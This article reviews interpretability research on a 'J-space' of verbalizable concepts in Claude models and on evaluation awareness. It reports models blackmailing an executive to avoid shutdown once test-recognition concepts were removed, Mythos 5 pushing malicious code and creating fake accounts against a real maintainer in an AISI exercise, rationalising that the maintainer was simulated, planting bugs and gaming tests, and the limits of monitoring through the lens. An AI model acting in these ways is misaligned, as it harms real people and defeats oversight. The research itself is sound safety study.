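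The swap worked less consistently in a larger test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. It put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 trials (53%).

Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers in a form that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match. The result shows that different operations can use the same representation of a concept, but not that they always do.

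### What survives without the J-space?

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant concept is there. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish that never named the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so finding it there did not show whether the model was using it.

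In another case, line length entered the J-space only when a question required it. A model that continues text with lines of a fixed width has to track their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move its line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

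The researchers then suppressed the J-space more generally. At each token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. They compared this modified Sonnet with an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on 14 tasks.

Sonnet did about as well after suppression as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammar, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. Heavy suppression reduced its accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken step. Sonnet also did much worse than Haiku on summaries, translation, analogies, trivia, writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

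Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But most of the tasks the model could still do under suppression ask it to choose or copy an answer, while those it did worse on ask it to produce one. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because suppression disturbed the prediction of ordinary text much less than it disturbed questions with an unspoken step, though both require the model to produce text. The researchers have no rule for predicting whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing it, but that would make it true by definition that the model can still do automatic tasks under suppression.

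### Training a model on what it would say if interrupted

If a model's unspoken reasoning uses representations of things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training, where "counterfactual" refers to an interruption that doesn't happen when the model is in use.

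The researchers collected ten thousand tasks, had Haiku 4.5 work on each, and stopped it at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" In one case, they stopped the model just after it had changed a program's save function to make a failing test pass.

The researchers gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task to use as a training answer. In its reflection on the save function, the model called the change deceptive. The researchers then trained the model to write the reflection without the principles in the prompt. They trained it only on the reflection, never on a better way to do the task.

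The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, and the model had to write a progress report. In 100 role-plays, the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase a law firm's fees. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (outright deceptive).

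After training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" before the model began its answer. To check whether these concepts caused the improvement, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, concepts removed | Trained, concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
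| Hidden aims | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Removing the concepts reversed most of the improvement in the first test and did not affect the original model, so the training seems to work largely through them. The second test is less clear, because removing the concepts also made the original model more deceptive, and the gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must therefore depend on concepts outside the list or on changes the lens doesn't capture.

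Nanda finds the technique interesting but thinks it is weak evidence for the J-space account in particular, because other theories of how language models work could also have suggested the technique.

### Is the J-space a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain share selected information through a workspace of limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues compare the functions of the J-space with those of this workspace, but take no position on whether a model has subjective experience.

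The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, find many parallels but important differences. They sent their objections while the paper was in progress, and Anthropic's team ran new experiments in response.

Their main objection was that information should enter a workspace completely or not at all, and a draft of the paper had not shown this. The researchers responded by mixing the input representations of two country names in different proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This supports the comparison, but the switch also appears in the whole activation, developing only somewhat later than in the J-space.

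Dehaene and Naccache also pointed out that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. The experiments with word lists partly address this, since many of the vectors represent the same idea. In another new test, Sonnet did moderately worse at arithmetic while also representing an unrelated concept. The commentators accept that the J-space has a limited capacity, but are unsure whether its limits resemble human ones.

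One test showed that a concept can have different uses at different layers. The model was given a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but not France, and was told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" concept from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it from earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. The model seems to need the early representation to identify which answer to avoid.

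The J-space also differs in structure from the brain's workspace. It has no dedicated units, whereas under the theory the brain's workspace relies on specialised neurons with long connections. The brain's workspace also depends on loops that keep information active, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache note that successive layers, and the text the model writes and then reads, may partly replace those loops.

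A workspace should also make its contents widely available. The next feed-forward stage amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies J-space contents between tokens. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a concept while the model read a prompt and later asked the model what it had detected. Switching off the attention heads reduced the share of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

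In the same commentary, Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are especially available for reports and reasoning, but doubt that these form a single system. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so it isn't surprising that they have large effects inside the network too. These directions could still affect the output through separate mechanisms.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically which directions the lens selects. Roughly, the lens favours directions along which a small change persists or grows through later layers and has a similar effect in different contexts. The paper leaves open whether these directions form a workspace.

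### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. It has a vector only for concepts that a single token can name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they don't yet know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

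Because of these gaps, a model may be planning something harmful even if the lens shows nothing suspicious. The plan might have no single-word name, or a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space as line breaks do.

### Tests on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens averaged over only 25 passages. Nanda reports that the core claims held up, but individual results were mixed. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. Tests with several languages and misspelt words succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed.

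The most important difference was that, on questions with an unspoken step, Qwen's answer changed more when the researchers swapped the answers than when they swapped the unspoken concepts. The replication therefore doesn't rule out that the representation of "France" contains some of the representation of "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that errors in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities may explain the failures with poetry and arithmetic.

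Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. Its developers found it easy to make swaps too strong in smaller models, so they had to edit fewer layers to get the result they wanted.

Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous text, such as a line that might or might not come from a poem. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice. The lens may have shown an operation the model was about to carry out, rather than a concept the text was about. But the evidence is preliminary, because removing the tokens' directions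 had little effect and the researchers chose the prompts by hand.

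## Does a model decide differently when it takes a situation to be unreal?

Safety tests usually present a model with an invented situation. For example, researchers may give the model emails from a fictional company and see whether it misuses them. If the model thinks the situation is invented, its choice may not reliably predict what it would do with a real company's emails. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to psychology studies, in which people who know they are being studied may behave differently. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform or seem better aligned than it is.

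In the earlier texts about blue and green cups, a phrase such as "in the painting" signalled which context the router should use. An invented email looks much like a real one, so the model has to infer that the situation is unreal. It could represent this in at least three ways: the emails are fiction, the situation is a test of its behaviour, or its actions have no real effect, so any email it sends will reach nobody.

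A situation can be fictional, a test, or free of real effects, and a model can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A novelist who asks for a blackmail letter wants fiction but isn't testing the model. When a company rehearses an update on a copy of its system, mistakes have no real effect, but the system isn't fictional. A security exercise on a live network is a test with real effects. The purpose of a test also matters, because a model has a reason to do whatever completes the task if it thinks someone is measuring its skill, and a reason to hold back if it thinks someone is checking its ethics.

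### Removing "fake" and "fictional"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an experiment on a well-known scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day.

Gurnee and colleagues examined the model's J-space (the unspoken concepts that the Jacobian lens can detect) before the model wrote anything. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. But "fake" and "fictional" had appeared earlier, as it read the beginning of the prompt.

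To test whether this recognition affected the model's choice, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the edit.

| | Unedited model | Concepts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

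If the edit had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the edited runs would be less than 1 in 8,000. The edit also changed the model's reasoning. Without it, the model typically began by calling the situation a test of its ethics and then declined. With it, the model treated the shutdown as real and sometimes concluded that blackmail was its only option. In most edited runs it still declined, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

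The 28 words include "fictional", "testing" and "simulation", so they cover all three kinds of unreality. We therefore can't tell from the comparison with unedited runs whether the model held back because it thought the story was invented, because it thought someone was assessing it, or because it thought blackmail would achieve nothing.

Some of these concepts also have other uses. "Fake" appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, and when Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. Removing "fake" might therefore make a model less likely to recognise dishonesty, including its own. In the experiment on reflection training, removing words such as "honestly" made even the original model more deceptive in one of the two tests. Removing 28 unrelated concepts from the blackmail runs would help to rule out general damage, but not this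 specific side effect.

In about 52 of the unedited runs, the model did not say that the scenario was a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of those either. We would expect about four attempts at the edited runs' 7% rate. The model may have recognised the test without saying so, as the early appearance of "fake" suggests, or the edit may have done more than remove that recognition. In either case, we can't treat runs in which a model doesn't mention a test as runs in which it doesn't recognise one.

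### Counting how often models mention a test

Most evidence about whether models recognise unreal situations still comes from what they write. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model. The safety organisation Apollo Research found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence about the model's alignment.

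By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had found in one test that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model can consider the possibility that a situation is unreal without accepting it, and the figure doesn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't considered it. In 100 such runs, only about four would be free of the suspicion, which is too few to show whether the model behaves differently without it.

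Even where the numbers allow it, comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can mislead. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of the first group and 80% of the second. Suspecting a test may have improved its behaviour, but the model may also have refused for ethical reasons and then mentioned the test while explaining its refusal. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. According to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model mentioned being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, while its reasoning about tests had changed less.

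A high rate would also matter less if the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, because the suspicion would then affect tests and real work alike. The little evidence available suggests that suspicion is rarer in real work. OpenAI reported that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal work, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 96% because it comes from another company's model and measures a different kind of suspicion.

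Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, partly because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. It cites the alignment tests of Mythos Preview, in which evaluators steered the model's activations.

### A real person mistaken for part of a test

In a July 2026 cybersecurity challenge, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the challenge in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm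 resulted.

Mythos 5 was right that it was taking part in a test, but it wrongly treated the maintainer as part of the exercise, calling them a "persona". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as reasoning that the website hosting the project was "genuinely real", so it had not assumed that everything was simulated.

Evaluators can cause similar mistakes. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In the AISI case, the model reached the false conclusion on its own.

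In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this conclusion mattered. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation and that the model was on the real internet. When they reran the model from the edited summaries, another program simulated the results of its actions, so the reruns could not harm anyone.

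For each version of the summary, the researchers let the model continue its task in some runs and asked it direct questions in others. When the summary included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, either preparing or attempting it.

When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The summary could therefore change the model's behavior, but information about who was real had no measurable effect. With 25 runs, though, the experiment could have missed a true fall of about ten percentage points in how often the model continued.

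A weakness of the replays is that the clarifications, which were true of the original incident, were now false because the maintainer was simulated. A model that had detected the simulation would have been right to disbelieve them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it reasoned about simulation so often. They consider this a smaller problem for Mythos 5, which had also attacked a real maintainer.

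### Why the answer and the action differ

Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed clear evidence of a gap: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

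The answers and the actions came from separate runs, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model represented the maintainer as real while attacking. The question may have prompted a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made. When the models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11–57% of runs, depending on the model.

Mythos 5 may also have changed its judgement as it worked. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked the question again after every turn. The further the model got with its task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

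Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. The most common relied on a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was the circular argument that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real person, so this person must be simulated.

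All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some of this imbalance is unsurprising, since the maintainer was real and a true conclusion is easier to support with valid arguments. The comparison between models is better evidence, because Mythos 5 produced more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, and lack of ability doesn't explain that. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks even when the reasoning was unsound, but they had no access to the training details.

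If they are right, the model's pursuit of its task helped produce the belief that the maintainer was unreal, so the belief was not simply the cause of the attack. AISI's evidence comes from the models' reasoning and answers, which may not match the representations that guided their actions. Reading and editing activations during the attack would test this more directly.

### Better behaviour or better recognition?

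AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to measure how common such attacks are. In each, the model had a permitted target and could also attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, how often it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and the main reason it gave for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Called results fabricated | Main reason for not attacking |
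|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
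| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The model that attacked most often rarely called the results fabricated, so disbelief in the environment can't explain all the attacks. It might explain many of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, although these still broke the rules of the challenge. A low attack rate doesn't always show restraint, since GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles.

The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they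 can't confidently credit better alignment. It could help to run an experiment like the one on blackmail, removing a newer model's recognition of the test and checking whether the attacks return.

### Why the two results are compatible

Gurnee and colleagues edited Sonnet 4.5's activations to remove signs of unreality, and the model behaved worse. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the text given to a different model, Mythos 5, to say that its target was real, but this did not make it behave better. Editing activations changed what Sonnet 4.5's later layers could use, whereas Mythos 5 could read the edited text, repeat it when asked, and still explain it away while it worked.

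The beliefs also give a model different reasons to act. A model can hold back because it thinks someone is testing its ethics, but if it thinks its target isn't a real person, it can have one less reason to hold back. The post *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggesting that models may behave worse when they recognise a test. A single score for "evaluation awareness" would combine these opposite effects, which could cancel out.

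For the same reason, a model that suspects a test can look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use. Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the model thinks that someone is checking its ethics. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 said the same about a maintainer who was real.
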